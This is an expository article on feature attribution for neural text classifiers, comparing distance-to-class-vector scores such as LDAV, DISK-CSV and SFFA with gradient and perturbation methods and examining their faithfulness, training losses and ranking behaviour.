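# Feature attribution for text classifiers: scores from representation distances compared with gradient and perturbation methods

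## Text classifiers, token scores and what a faithful explanation is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of several topics for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the words into long lists of numbers and compute the label from those. A person can inspect all of that arithmetic and still not know why the network labelled a particular review negative. Feature attribution methods try to explain such decisions by giving each word, or piece of a word, a score for its part in the decision. Readers usually see these scores as highlighting on the text.

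Most attribution methods either change the text and measure how the output changes, or differentiate the output with respect to the input. A smaller group gives a word a high score if its vector is close to a vector representing the predicted class. These scores take little compute and are easy to visualize. However, closeness to a class is not the same as influence on the decision, and how well the two match depends on how the classifier computes the label from the text.

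### From a review to a label

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates classification with a phrase from a film review, "entirely predictable and lacks energy". The classifier first splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a widely used network for this kind of task, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits any word outside it into smaller pieces that are in it. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its static embedding, which the model looks up in a table. In the original BERT, this vector is 768 numbers long. The static embedding of "energy" is the same in a film review as in a physics paper.

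The network's layers then mix these vectors. In a transformer, the architecture of BERT and most later language models, each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. An LSTM, an older design, passes information along the text one token at a time. Both produce a contextual representation, a vector for this occurrence of the token in this text. Jurafsky and Martin show that BERT's vectors for "die" form separate clusters for the singular of "dice", the verb, and the German article. In the review, the static embedding of "energy" might well be close to those of words of praise, while its contextual representation can reflect the "lacks" before it. A distance score can be computed from either vector, and the results may differ.

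To label a text, the classifier first produces one vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. One way is to average the token vectors. BERT instead puts an extra token, CLS, at the front of every text and uses that token's final vector.

Last comes the output layer, which holds one weight vector per class. Write $h$ for the pooled vector and $w_c$ for the weight vector of class $c$. The score for the class is

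$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where the dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and $b_c$ is a constant that some models leave out. This score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose the review gets a logit of 2 for negative and −1 for positive, which makes the probability of negative about 0.95. If the positive logit drops to −3, the probability of negative rises to 0.99, even though the negative logit hasn't changed. Because softmax makes each class's probability depend on every logit, the explanation library described in *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) explains logits by default.

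*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier as simple as this sketch. It averages the token vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and trains only the output layer. For two-class tasks, it uses one weight vector instead of two, which loses nothing because a two-class softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The label depends on which side of the boundary the text falls. The weight vectors are the obvious candidates for vectors that represent classes. The alternative is to train a separate class vector alongside the classifier.

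### One number per token

For a text of $T$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_T$, a token attribution is a vector of $T$ numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_T$. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) defines $\phi_i$ as the importance of token $t_i$ for the score of the predicted class. The attribution depends on the class, so computing it for "positive" when the model has predicted "negative" gives a different vector.

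The meaning of each score in that vector depends on the method. Shapley values average a token's effect over many subsets of the text. According to the newsletter article *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a positive value means that the token's presence raised the log probability of the output, and a negative value means that it lowered it. Both effects are measured relative to a baseline that stands in for the token's absence. For example, "lacks" could be deleted or replaced with a token that means "unknown word", and its score may differ between the two. Some methods, and some users of Shapley values, discard the sign. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) took absolute values in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* to find influential words regardless of the direction of their effect, and accepted that this hides the direction.

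What the size of a token score means depends on what the method guarantees. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which uses derivatives, both have a property called completeness, which means that the token scores add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose the review's logit for "negative" is 2.0, and 0.2 when every token is absent. The scores must then sum to 1.8, perhaps as 0.9 for "predictable", 0.6 for "lacks", 0.2 for "entirely", 0.1 for "energy" and 0 for "and". It is then meaningful to say that "predictable" accounts for half of the change in the logit. A method that guarantees only a ranking could return 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the same five words and be equally correct. Its scores would show that "predictable" mattered more than "lacks", but not that it mattered 1.5 times as much. Distance scores, in their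 basic form, guarantee only a ranking, because nothing in the definition of a distance makes the distances in a text add up to a logit.

Readers also sometimes care about units longer than a token. An actor's name may take up four or five tokens, so their scores have to be combined, and Eshuijs and colleagues tried both the sum and the maximum. The library of Poché and colleagues reports scores for whole words unless the user asks for tokens.

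A list of separate token scores assumes that each token contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. In "lacks energy", for example, the two words express the complaint together, so any division of the score between them is partly a convention. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, covers methods that score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases for this reason, but the single list remains the most common form.

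### Families of methods

Distance methods score a token by how close its vector is to a class vector. Gradient methods take the derivatives of the output with respect to the input vectors, so a token gets a large score if a small shift in its vector would change the output a lot. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens and record the change in the output. Gradient and perturbation methods are closely related because, as Poché and colleagues point out, a gradient is the limiting case of a perturbation as the change shrinks towards zero. Both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, whereas a distance score depends only on the two vectors being compared.

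"Model-agnostic" describes the access a method needs, though lists of methods often present it as a separate family. A model-agnostic method needs only the ability to feed in texts and see the outputs. Examples include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text, and Kernel SHAP, a sampling procedure for Shapley values. Both perturb the input, so they are also perturbation methods. Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2022), in *Locally Distributed Activation Vectors for Guided Feature Attribution*, correctly describe LIME as both model-agnostic and perturbation-based. Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model, as do distance methods, which require the token vectors and a class vector but no derivatives. Of the three, only perturbation methods can be used on a classifier behind a commercial interface that returns just labels and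 probabilities.

Some attribution methods change how the classifier is trained, while post-hoc methods explain one that has already been trained, so people can apply them to almost any model. Babiker and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations rely on heuristic rules that need not have any relation to the model's actual behaviour. They propose training class vectors, which they call locally distributed activation vectors (LDAVs), together with the classifier. Distance scores can also be post-hoc, for example when they use distances to the output-layer weights of an existing model.

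Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that an explanation is more trustworthy because it was built into the training. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, by the same tests that post-hoc methods have to pass. Their example is attention, the weights with which a transformer layer mixes information between tokens. Researchers had taken these weights for a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on it. The same caution applies to trained class vectors, because a vector can sit close to the typical words of a class even if the classifier doesn't use that vector to make its decision.

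### Faithfulness and plausibility

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. The difference is clearest when a classifier has learned to rely on irrelevant features, because a faithful explanation may then be implausible.

Eshuijs and colleagues deliberately built such a classifier. They swapped actors' names into about seventy film reviews, 0.3% of the training set, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The classifier, a version of the language model GPT-2, correctly labelled 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% when the researchers swapped in the actor from the negative reviews. Swapping the actor from the positive reviews into negative test reviews cut accuracy from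 70% to 33%. Only the name had changed, so it must have switched the label of at least three in ten positive reviews.

In the paper's example review, the writer excitedly starts a Morgan Freeman film and immediately dozes off. If Freeman is the "good" actor and the classifier labels the review positive because of him, a faithful attribution gives the high scores to "Morgan" and "Freeman". Readers may think the explanation is broken, since an actor's name is not an opinion about the film. An attribution that highlighted "excitedly" would look much more sensible, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the actor's name.

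The effect also occurs outside GPT-2. When Grunenwald and colleagues trained their plain averaging classifier on reviews with planted names, it reached 76% accuracy on unaltered test reviews, 87% when the name agreed with the label and 57% when the name contradicted it. Classifiers can also learn to rely on names that were already in the reviews. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a simple word-counting classifier of film reviews that gave "spielberg" a large positive weight, and gave "seagal", after the martial-arts actor, a larger weight than "failure". *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that "Spielberg" lies among genuine words of praise in a trained classifier's representation space. This is encouraging for distance scores, which would pick out the name,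 but it doesn't establish whether the name decided the classification of any given review, because a word can lie in the positive region and still be outweighed by the rest of the text.

Some common ways of judging explanations, such as asking people to rate the highlighting or comparing it with words that human annotators have marked, measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Annotators mark the words they think the model should use. Even when explanations help people make better decisions, this is weak evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

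They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. Babiker and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a method is faithful if it can identify the features that the model used most. This definition concerns only the top-ranked features, and it suits the usual check, a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored tokens and measures how the prediction changes.

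Explanations need to be checked because attribution methods contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that each method defines importance through its own assumptions, so the methods disagree partly because they measure different things. But for an ordinary classifier and text, there is no known correct explanation to compare them against. Sun describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with different tests capturing different aspects of it.

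### The datasets

Six collections of labelled English text recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing | Positive, negative |
| SST-2 | Single sentences and phrases from film reviews | Positive, negative |
| AG News | 127,600 short news articles | World, sports, business, science and technology |
| DBpedia | Short descriptions drawn from Wikipedia | The kind of thing described, such as a company or an athlete (14 classes) |
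| SNLI | Pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| MultiNLI | The same kind of pairs, from many genres of speech and writing | Entailment, contradiction, neutral |

Babiker and colleagues give 15 classes for DBpedia, one more than the standard release has.

A distance score fits the two inference datasets less well. "Dreadful" is negative wherever it appears and "goalkeeper" suggests sport, so we can reasonably expect their vectors to lie near a class. But contradiction is a relation between two sentences. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples from MultiNLI, the premise is that tourist offices can be very helpful and the hypothesis is that they are never of any help. No word in either sentence is contradictory by itself. "Never" comes closest, but like the actor's name, it is an unreliable cue. Classifiers trained on such pairs have been found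 to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise.

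## Training a classifier together with one vector per class

When class vectors are trained along with the classifier, each one starts as random numbers. Extra terms in the loss (the quantity that training reduces) move it towards the representations of the texts in its class.

Training a classifier together with one vector per class predates its use for explanation. Ordinary classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. This separates the classes but doesn't require members of the same class to lie close together, which is a drawback in face recognition. *Center Loss Regularization for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a 2016 remedy called center loss. It gives each class $y$ a centre $c_y$ and adds the term $\lambda\|h-c_y\|^2$ to cross-entropy, where $h$ is the input vector to the output layer. Training then updates the network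 and the centres together.

Each $h$ vector represents a whole input, so a centre among them is of little use for scoring words. The methods in this section instead tie the class vector to static embeddings. Babiker's doctoral thesis, *Deep Interpretable Modelling* (2023), collects several of them. The earliest, from 2020, selected a few words from the text and moved their average closer to a "concept vector" whenever the prediction was correct.

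### DISK-CSV and its nearest-vector classifier

The method of Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, was meant to extract a small, readable classifier from a large network while the large one was still training. Write $x_i$ for the static embedding of token $i$, $\bar x$ for the average over the text, $v_c$ for the class vector of class $c$, and $\hat y$ for the class that the network predicts. The loss is

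$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\bigl(1-\cos(\bar x,\tanh v_{\hat y})\bigr) + \lambda_2\bigl(1-\cos(h,\tanh v_{\hat y})\bigr) - \lambda_3 D.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The $\lambda_1$ term, which the paper calls semantic, turns the average embedding and the class vector towards each other. The $\lambda_2$ term does the same for the network's final hidden state $h$ and the class vector, so the class vector picks up some of what the upper layers have learned. This requires $h$ and the embeddings to have the same number of dimensions, here 128. $D$ is the sum of the squared distances between class vectors. The loss subtracts $D$, so training pushes the class vectors apart. The tanh function maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of an LSTM's hidden state.

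After training, the small classifier keeps only the embeddings and the class vectors. It averages the embeddings of a text and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the average. It no longer applies the tanh to $v_c$, which makes little difference when the entries of $v_c$ are small.

Babiker and colleagues trained six kinds of network on four datasets. The nearest-vector classifier was more accurate than the ordinary network in all 24 combinations. The table shows results for two of the six networks on three of the datasets.

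| Network and dataset | Network, cross-entropy only | Network, full loss | Nearest-vector classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Transformer, AG News | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Transformer, DBpedia | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, AG News | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| LSTM, DBpedia | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The fourth dataset is nurses' notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, labelled "go to hospital" or "home care". On this dataset, the Transformer scored 0.66 and the nearest-vector classifier scored 0.72.

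A classifier that averages embeddings can't tell "not good, just bad" from "not bad, just good". If it beats networks that use word order, either word order mattered little on these tasks or the networks were trained too poorly to use it. Both seem likely. The reviews were cut to 50 tokens and the news stories to 20, all embeddings were initialized randomly, and the researchers did no tuning on validation data. The paper lists only 5,600 training texts and 63,000 test texts for DBpedia, while the later LDAV paper lists the reverse. If the smaller training figure is right, an LSTM learning 50,000 word vectors from 5,600 texts could easily end up at 0.69.

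"Distillation" is also a doubtful name for this method. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large model's probabilities. Here the small classifier shares the network's embeddings, which cross-entropy trains on the true labels, and the other loss terms use only the predicted class and the hidden state. Those shared embeddings may be the main reason the small classifier beats the network every time. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, an averaged-embedding classifier trained directly on the labels with no network above it.

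The main consequence for explanation is that there are now two classifiers, which sometimes disagree. On IMDB, the Transformer trained with the full loss labels 77.9% of reviews correctly, and the nearest-vector classifier labels 81.9% correctly. They must therefore give different labels to at least 4% of the test reviews, or about 1,000 of 25,000. Similarity to the class vectors determines the nearest-vector classifier's label, so it is a natural explanation of that classifier, but it may not explain the Transformer.

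The small classifier has almost as many parameters as the Transformer. For the health-line data, it has 2,966,528, which is 128 for each of the 23,174 vocabulary entries and two class vectors, while the Transformer has 3,049,602. Removing the Transformer's layers saves under 3% of the parameters, though it cuts the time per prediction from 0.085 to 0.007 seconds. Babiker writes in his conclusion that the compressed model needs less than half of the original parameters, which is inconsistent with these counts.

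In another experiment, removing the semantic term on DBpedia lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.88 to 0.04. The published accuracy without the term is 0.624, which looks like a misplaced decimal point because the recall is only 0.058. DBpedia's 14 classes are equal in size, so if recall is averaged over these and the researchers' extra fifteenth class, which is presumably empty, it equals 14/15 of the accuracy. The full method's results fit this ratio almost exactly (accuracy 0.9438, recall 0.8809), and by the same ratio a recall of 0.0582 implies an accuracy of 0.0624. The classifier therefore performed at about chance level, which is unsurprising because only the semantic term compares class vectors with averaged embeddings.

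### One training step with LDAV

The 2022 LDAV paper keeps the network as the classifier and uses the class vectors only to explain it. Babiker and colleagues dropped the hidden-state term and the tanh. In the notation above, their loss is $L = L_1 + L_2 - L_3$, where $L_1$ is cross-entropy and

$$L_2 = \rho_1\bigl(1-\cos(\bar x, v_{\hat y})\bigr), \qquad L_3 = \rho_2\sum_i\sum_j \|v_i - v_j\|^2.$$

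Babiker gives both weights as 0.9, after trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

Suppose the text is the earlier phrase "entirely predictable and lacks energy", labeled negative. The model looks up five static embeddings, assuming one token per word. The network's layers turn these into the vector $h$ and then into probabilities, which are used to compute $L_1$. The model also averages the five embeddings to get $\bar x$. If the network predicts negative, $L_2$ compares $\bar x$ with the negative class vector. $L_3$ doesn't depend on the text. Backpropagation then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the total loss.

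| Term | Class vectors | Static embeddings | Upper layers and output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Stay put | Move so that the correct label becomes more probable | Move so that the correct label becomes more probable |
| $L_2$ | The predicted class's vector turns towards the text's average | All tokens in the text shift so that their average turns towards the predicted class's vector | Stay put |
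| $L_3$ | All move apart | Stay put | Stay put |

The model doesn't use the class vectors to compute its prediction, so they can affect the prediction only through the embeddings, which $L_1$ and $L_2$ both adjust. Without the hidden-state term, the loss also no longer compares a class vector with anything the upper layers compute. The thesis restates DISK-CSV without that term and prints the same results, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether the term mattered.

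$L_2$ also treats all the tokens in a text alike. Because $\bar x$ is a plain average, each of the five embeddings receives the same push. Differences between words emerge only over many texts. "And" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its pushes largely cancel, while "lacks" occurs mostly in reviews that the network classifies as negative, so it moves towards the negative vector. The term depends on which words occur in texts with a given predicted label, not on which words triggered the prediction, although Babiker and colleagues describe the aim as bringing the class vector close to the words that trigger the class. An actor's name that occurs only in positive reviews would move towards the positive vector even if the network's upper layers did not use it.

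$L_2$ uses the predicted class rather than the true one because the class vectors are meant to record what the network does. When the network misclassifies a positive review as negative, $L_2$ turns the review's words towards the negative vector, while $L_1$ pulls the embeddings the other way. Early in training, when predictions are close to random, the class vectors follow largely arbitrary mixtures of texts.

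In SNLI, the label describes a relation between two sentences, so Babiker and colleagues average each sentence separately, multiply the two averages element by element, and align the product with the vector for entailment, contradiction or neutral. The network's accuracy was about 84%, close to that of the same network without class vectors.

### Nothing in the loss limits the class vectors

As written, the loss $L_1 + L_2 - L_3$ has no minimum, because $L_3$ can grow without limit. Doubling the length of every class vector doubles the distances between them, which makes $L_3$ four times as large. The other two terms don't change, because $L_1$ doesn't involve the class vectors and $L_2$ uses a cosine, which depends only on their direction.

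How hard $L_3$ pushes follows from its derivative. With $k$ classes, and $\bar v$ as the mean of the class vectors, the push on each one is

$$4\rho_2 k\,(v_c - \bar v).$$

$L_3$ pushes every class vector directly away from the mean, and the push gets stronger as the vector gets further away. The force with which $L_2$ turns a class vector is inversely proportional to the vector's length. For two opposite vectors of equal length and weights of 0.9, the push from $L_3$ exceeds the strongest force $L_2$ can exert once the vectors are about 0.35 long. From then on, training mostly adjusts the embeddings to fit the class vectors, rather than the reverse.

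This also predicts the directions of the class vectors. Their displacements from the mean always add up to zero, so when there are two classes and the displacements are much larger than the mean, the two vectors must be nearly opposite. The published scores are consistent with this. In the 2021 paper, "good" has a cosine of 0.756 with the positive vector and −0.752 with the negative one, and "chest pain" has 0.958 with "go to hospital" and −0.959 with "home care". For LDAV, Babiker and colleagues found negative correlations between all pairs of class vectors on IMDB and AG News. Nothing in the loss favours right angles, and the two-class vectors ended up opposite, although they describe the objective as making unrelated words orthogonal (at right angles).

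In practice the vectors stop growing when training stops. Adam, the optimiser used here, typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate, 0.0001, per step. IMDB's 25,000 training reviews in batches of 256 make 98 steps per pass, or 24,500 steps over the maximum of 250 passes. Each number could therefore change by about 2.5 in total, and a vector of 128 such numbers could reach a length of about 28. Training normally ended sooner, after ten passes without improvement on validation data. The final length thus depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule, which are unrelated to explanation. The papers report no lengths, so it is unclear how far the vectors grew. Their length can't affect the predictions directly, but it affects the LDAV score, which uses Euclidean distance.

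Research on class centres offers several ways to avoid the problem. Ordinary center loss has no separation term, and its squared distance keeps each centre close to its examples. If anything, it has the opposite problem, since *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes* (2017) reports that it made the feature vectors too short and hurt performance. *Triplet-Center Loss for Multi-View 3D Object Retrieval* (2018) requires only that an example be closer to its own centre than to the nearest other centre by a fixed margin, and stops pushing once that margin is reached. *Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks* (2017) penalises the distance to the correct centre relative to the sum of the distances to the others. Its centres spread out to an average distance of about 50, compared with 10 to 15 for center loss. *Center Contrastive Loss for Metric Learning* (2023)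 has the simplest remedy, which is to scale all examples and centres to length one. LDAV could do the same with one more line of code.

### Accuracy, and cosine against Euclidean distance

The extra terms didn't reduce LDAV's accuracy. With a bidirectional LSTM, accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.81 on IMDB, from 0.90 to 0.94 on DBpedia, and from 0.81 to 0.82 on an 11-class set of consumer complaints about financial products, and it stayed at 0.88 on AG News. Babiker and colleagues ran the Transformer with two versions of $L_2$, one using cosine distance and the other Euclidean distance.

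| Dataset | Cross-entropy only | Full loss, cosine $L_2$ | Full loss, Euclidean $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| DBpedia | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The results are averages of five runs without a reported spread, so the gains of one or two points may be noise. The safer conclusion is that the cosine version doesn't hurt performance. An improvement is still plausible, because $L_2$ gives the embeddings a training signal that doesn't have to pass through the upper layers. In the 2021 experiments, the networks that gained most were the plain LSTM and a similar design, the GRU, on DBpedia, and these have to carry information from the whole text to the last token.

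The Euclidean version lowered accuracy on every dataset, drastically on DBpedia. Babiker and colleagues attribute cosine's success to its built-in normalisation and the geometry it creates. The unbounded $L_3$ suggests a more specific reason. If $L_2$ measures Euclidean distance, a text's average embedding has to follow its class vector, and $L_3$ keeps pushing the class vectors outwards. The network then has to classify from inputs that keep shifting. With cosine, a class vector can move outwards without pulling the embeddings with it. The push also grows with the number of classes, so at the same distance from the mean it is seven and a half times as strong with 15 classes as with two. This would help to explain why DBpedia lost the most accuracy. The other three datasets fit this pattern less well, since AG News, with four classes, lost less than IMDB, with two. Measuring the vectors'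 lengths during training would show whether this explanation is right.

So using cosine may be why the lack of a limit on $L_3$ does not damage the classifier, but cosine does not keep the class vectors near the words they are later compared with.

### "Why p and not q?"

With a vector for every class, one can also ask why the classifier labeled a story about a mobile-phone pioneer as science and technology rather than business. In a contrastive extension from 2022, which Babiker includes in his thesis, a token's score is its cosine with the predicted class's vector minus its cosine with the other class's vector. A token with the same cosine to both vectors scores zero, however typical it is of either class.

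The training objective changes in two ways. Tokens no longer count equally in the text's average. Each gets a weight that depends on its cosine with the plain average, so words typical of the text count for more. The effect is mild, because the weights are exponentials of numbers between −1 and 1 and can differ by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. The loss also gains a term that turns the text away from the vectors of the other classes:

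$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 1000\,L_{\text{attract}} - 10\,L_{\text{repel}} - 1000\,L_{\text{pair}}.$$

$L_{\text{attract}}$ and $L_{\text{repel}}$ are bounded because they use cosine distance. $L_{\text{pair}}$ is still the squared distance between class vectors, which is unbounded, and its weight is now 1,000.

On AG News, which has four classes, the contrastive scores often highlighted different words from the ordinary scores. On IMDB, which has two, both kinds of explanation were the same. Babiker attributes this to the nature of contrastive questions when there are only two classes. A simpler explanation is that if the two class vectors are opposite, a token's cosine with one is minus its cosine with the other, so the contrastive score is twice the ordinary score and ranks the words identically. For the same reason, "why positive and not negative" and "why negative and not positive" must produce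 reversed rankings, and Babiker found no overlap between the top words for the two questions. The contrastive score can therefore add something only when there are three or more classes.

### SFFA: the output layer's weights as class vectors

The last method in the thesis, Soft Faithful Feature Attribution (SFFA), uses the output layer's weight vectors, the $w_c$ that turn $h$ into logits, instead of separate class vectors. Babiker designed it for hierarchical explanations, which score phrases as well as words and are also the subject of *From Intermediate Representations to Explanations* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2023). In face recognition, *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes* had also already used the weight vector as a class centre, comparing only angles and leaving the lengths of the features unconstrained. It also noted that a separately trained centre is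 trained only on examples of its own class, whereas cross-entropy adjusts a weight vector on examples of every class.

This removes one weakness of LDAV, since the class vector now takes part in the decision. It also makes a separation term unnecessary, because cross-entropy already keeps the weight vectors apart. But $w_c$ multiplies $h$, the output of the upper layers, and has no natural relation to the static embeddings at the bottom. SFFA has to create that relation by training, with the loss

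$$L = \frac{1}{\lambda}\bigl(1-\cos(\bar{x}', w_{\hat y})\bigr) + L_{\text{CE}},$$

where $\bar{x}'$ is a modified average of the embeddings. A stop-gradient, an instruction to treat $w_{\hat y}$ as a constant in the first term, prevents that term from moving the weight vector. Only the embeddings, and a linear layer directly after them, turn towards it. Cross-entropy alone decides where the weight vectors go.

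Dividing the alignment term by $\lambda$ gives it a very large weight. The thesis gives 0.0006 as the best value, which multiplies the term by about 1,700. The training details list 0.001 for sentiment and 0.00001 for AG News and SNLI, which multiply it by 1,000 and 100,000. With any of these values, the alignment term probably determines the embeddings almost alone, and the upper layers, which are trained only on cross-entropy, learn to classify from the resulting embeddings. Babiker found that smaller values of $\lambda$ gave better explanations, as expected if a larger weight aligns words more closely with the weight vectors. But this also means that the method explains a network whose embeddings were trained to fit the explanation.

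The modified average is an attempt to take account of word order. Babiker's example is a pair of sentences built from the same words, with "don't" applied to liking the actor in one and to liking the movie in the other. Their plain averages are identical. SFFA replaces each embedding $x_i$ with

$$x_i' = (\mathrm{PE}(i) + x_i)\odot x_i,$$

where $\mathrm{PE}(i)$ is a fixed list of numbers for position $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. "Don't" is the second word of one sentence and the eighth of the other, so it now contributes differently and the averages differ. However, the formula only records that "don't" came second or eighth. It doesn't connect the word with the "like" after it, so the average still carries no sign of what was negated.

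Accuracy hardly changed despite the heavy alignment term. A bidirectional LSTM scored 0.79 on IMDB and 0.89 on Yelp reviews, both with and without SFFA. With SFFA, the accuracy of a convolutional network, which reads short runs of words, fell from 0.797 to 0.79 on IMDB and rose from 0.876 to 0.886 on AG News. These figures are averages of two runs.

### Pretrained models

Most current classifiers start from a pretrained model such as BERT, and the sources disagree on whether class vectors can be added to one. Babiker writes in his LDAV chapter that the vectors "do not work with pre-trained models" and require training the whole network. But in his introduction he lists pretrained Transformers among the models that LDAV works with, and he and colleagues added LDAV to RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and fine-tuned the model on IMDB and AG News.

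The two statements are compatible if "pre-trained" means a finished classifier in the first case and a starting point in the second. Training can start from a pretrained encoder as long as it may still change the encoder's embeddings. A classifier that is already trained and deployed needs further training to get LDAVs, and that training would change the model one wanted to explain. The extra terms also slow training, which takes about five times as long as usual according to Babiker.

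The LDAV paper doesn't give RoBERTa's accuracy with the added terms, but the thesis does for SFFA. RoBERTa went from 0.838 to 0.840 on IMDB and from 0.916 to 0.915 on Yelp, but on AG News it fell from 0.907 to 0.892, the largest loss in any of the SFFA comparisons. The alignment term may reduce a pretrained model's accuracy more because it rearranges embeddings that already carry what the model learned from a large body of text.

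## Turning distances into token scores

To explain a prediction with LDAV, Babiker and colleagues measure how far each token's static embedding $x_i$ lies from the predicted class's vector, here written $v$. The Euclidean distance is

$$\alpha_i = \|x_i - v\| = \sqrt{\sum_j (x_{ij} - v_j)^2}.$$

The LDAV score standardises this distance over the text and reverses the sign:

$$s_i = -\frac{\alpha_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

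where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in that text. A token at the average distance scores 0, and a token one standard deviation closer than average scores 1.

Babiker explains in his thesis that raw distances are the reverse of importance scores, since small distances mean high importance, and that standardised scores are easy to interpret. He decided against using the inverse of the distance because it can become very large. For example, a token at distance 0.01 would score 100, far above the other tokens in the text.

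Because the embeddings are static, "superb" is equally far from the positive vector in every review. The rest of the review affects its score only through the predicted class and the other distances used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. So if "superb" outranks "great" in one review that the network labels positive, it does so in every positive-labeled review that contains both words.

For SNLI, Babiker and colleagues multiply each premise token's embedding, element by element, by the average embedding of the hypothesis, then measure the distance from this product to the class vector. They treat hypothesis tokens the same way, using the premise's average. This multiplication fits the training objective because the average of the products over the premise is the vector that $L_2$ aligned with the class vector. A word that occurs in both sentences can get two different scores.

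### Euclidean distance, cosine and dot product

DISK-CSV and SFFA score a token by its cosine with the class vector instead. A third option is the dot product $v \cdot x_i$, as in the output layer. The three measures can rank the same tokens differently. In an invented two-dimensional example, the class vector is $(2, 0)$ and the text has three tokens.

| Token | Embedding | Distance | LDAV score | Cosine | Dot product |
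|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | +1.41 | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.90 | −0.63 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| superb | (4, 0) | 2.00 | −0.78 | 1.00 | 8.0 |

"Superb" points in exactly the same direction as the class vector and is twice as long. Cosine and dot product therefore put it first, while Euclidean distance puts it last, behind "the". Expanding the squared distance shows why:

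$$\|x - v\|^2 = \|v\|^2 - \left(2\,v\cdot x - \|x\|^2\right).$$

Within one text, $\|v\|^2$ is the same for every token, so ranking tokens by closeness is the same as ranking them by $2\,v\cdot x - \|x\|^2$. This is twice the dot product minus a penalty equal to the squared length of the token's vector. In the example, it equals 3.71 for "great", 0.38 for "the" and 0 for "superb", because the penalty for "superb" and twice its dot product are both 16.

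The dot product grows in proportion to the class vector's length, but the penalty doesn't depend on the class vector. As the class vector gets longer, the penalty matters less and the ranking approaches that of the dot product alone. Changing only the class vector's length, not its direction, gives four different rankings of the three tokens.

| Length of the class vector | Ranking by Euclidean distance |
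|---|---|
| Below 0.81 | the, great, superb |
| 0.81 to 2.05 | great, the, superb |
| 2.05 to 2.74 | great, superb, the |
| Above 2.74 | superb, great, the |

The LDAV score of "great" also falls from +1.41 to about −0.23 as the class vector gets longer, even though the word's embedding stays the same. The lengths of LDAV's class vectors are unpublished, so it is unclear whether LDAV scores in practice behave like dot products or penalise long embeddings.

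If all tokens had embeddings of the same length, the three measures would rank them identically. Otherwise, the rankings can differ. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) describes a medical image classifier that compares each image patch with class vectors by cosine and offers the dot product as an alternative setting. Switching to the dot product can change how the patches rank. The classifier also multiplies the cosine by a learned positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

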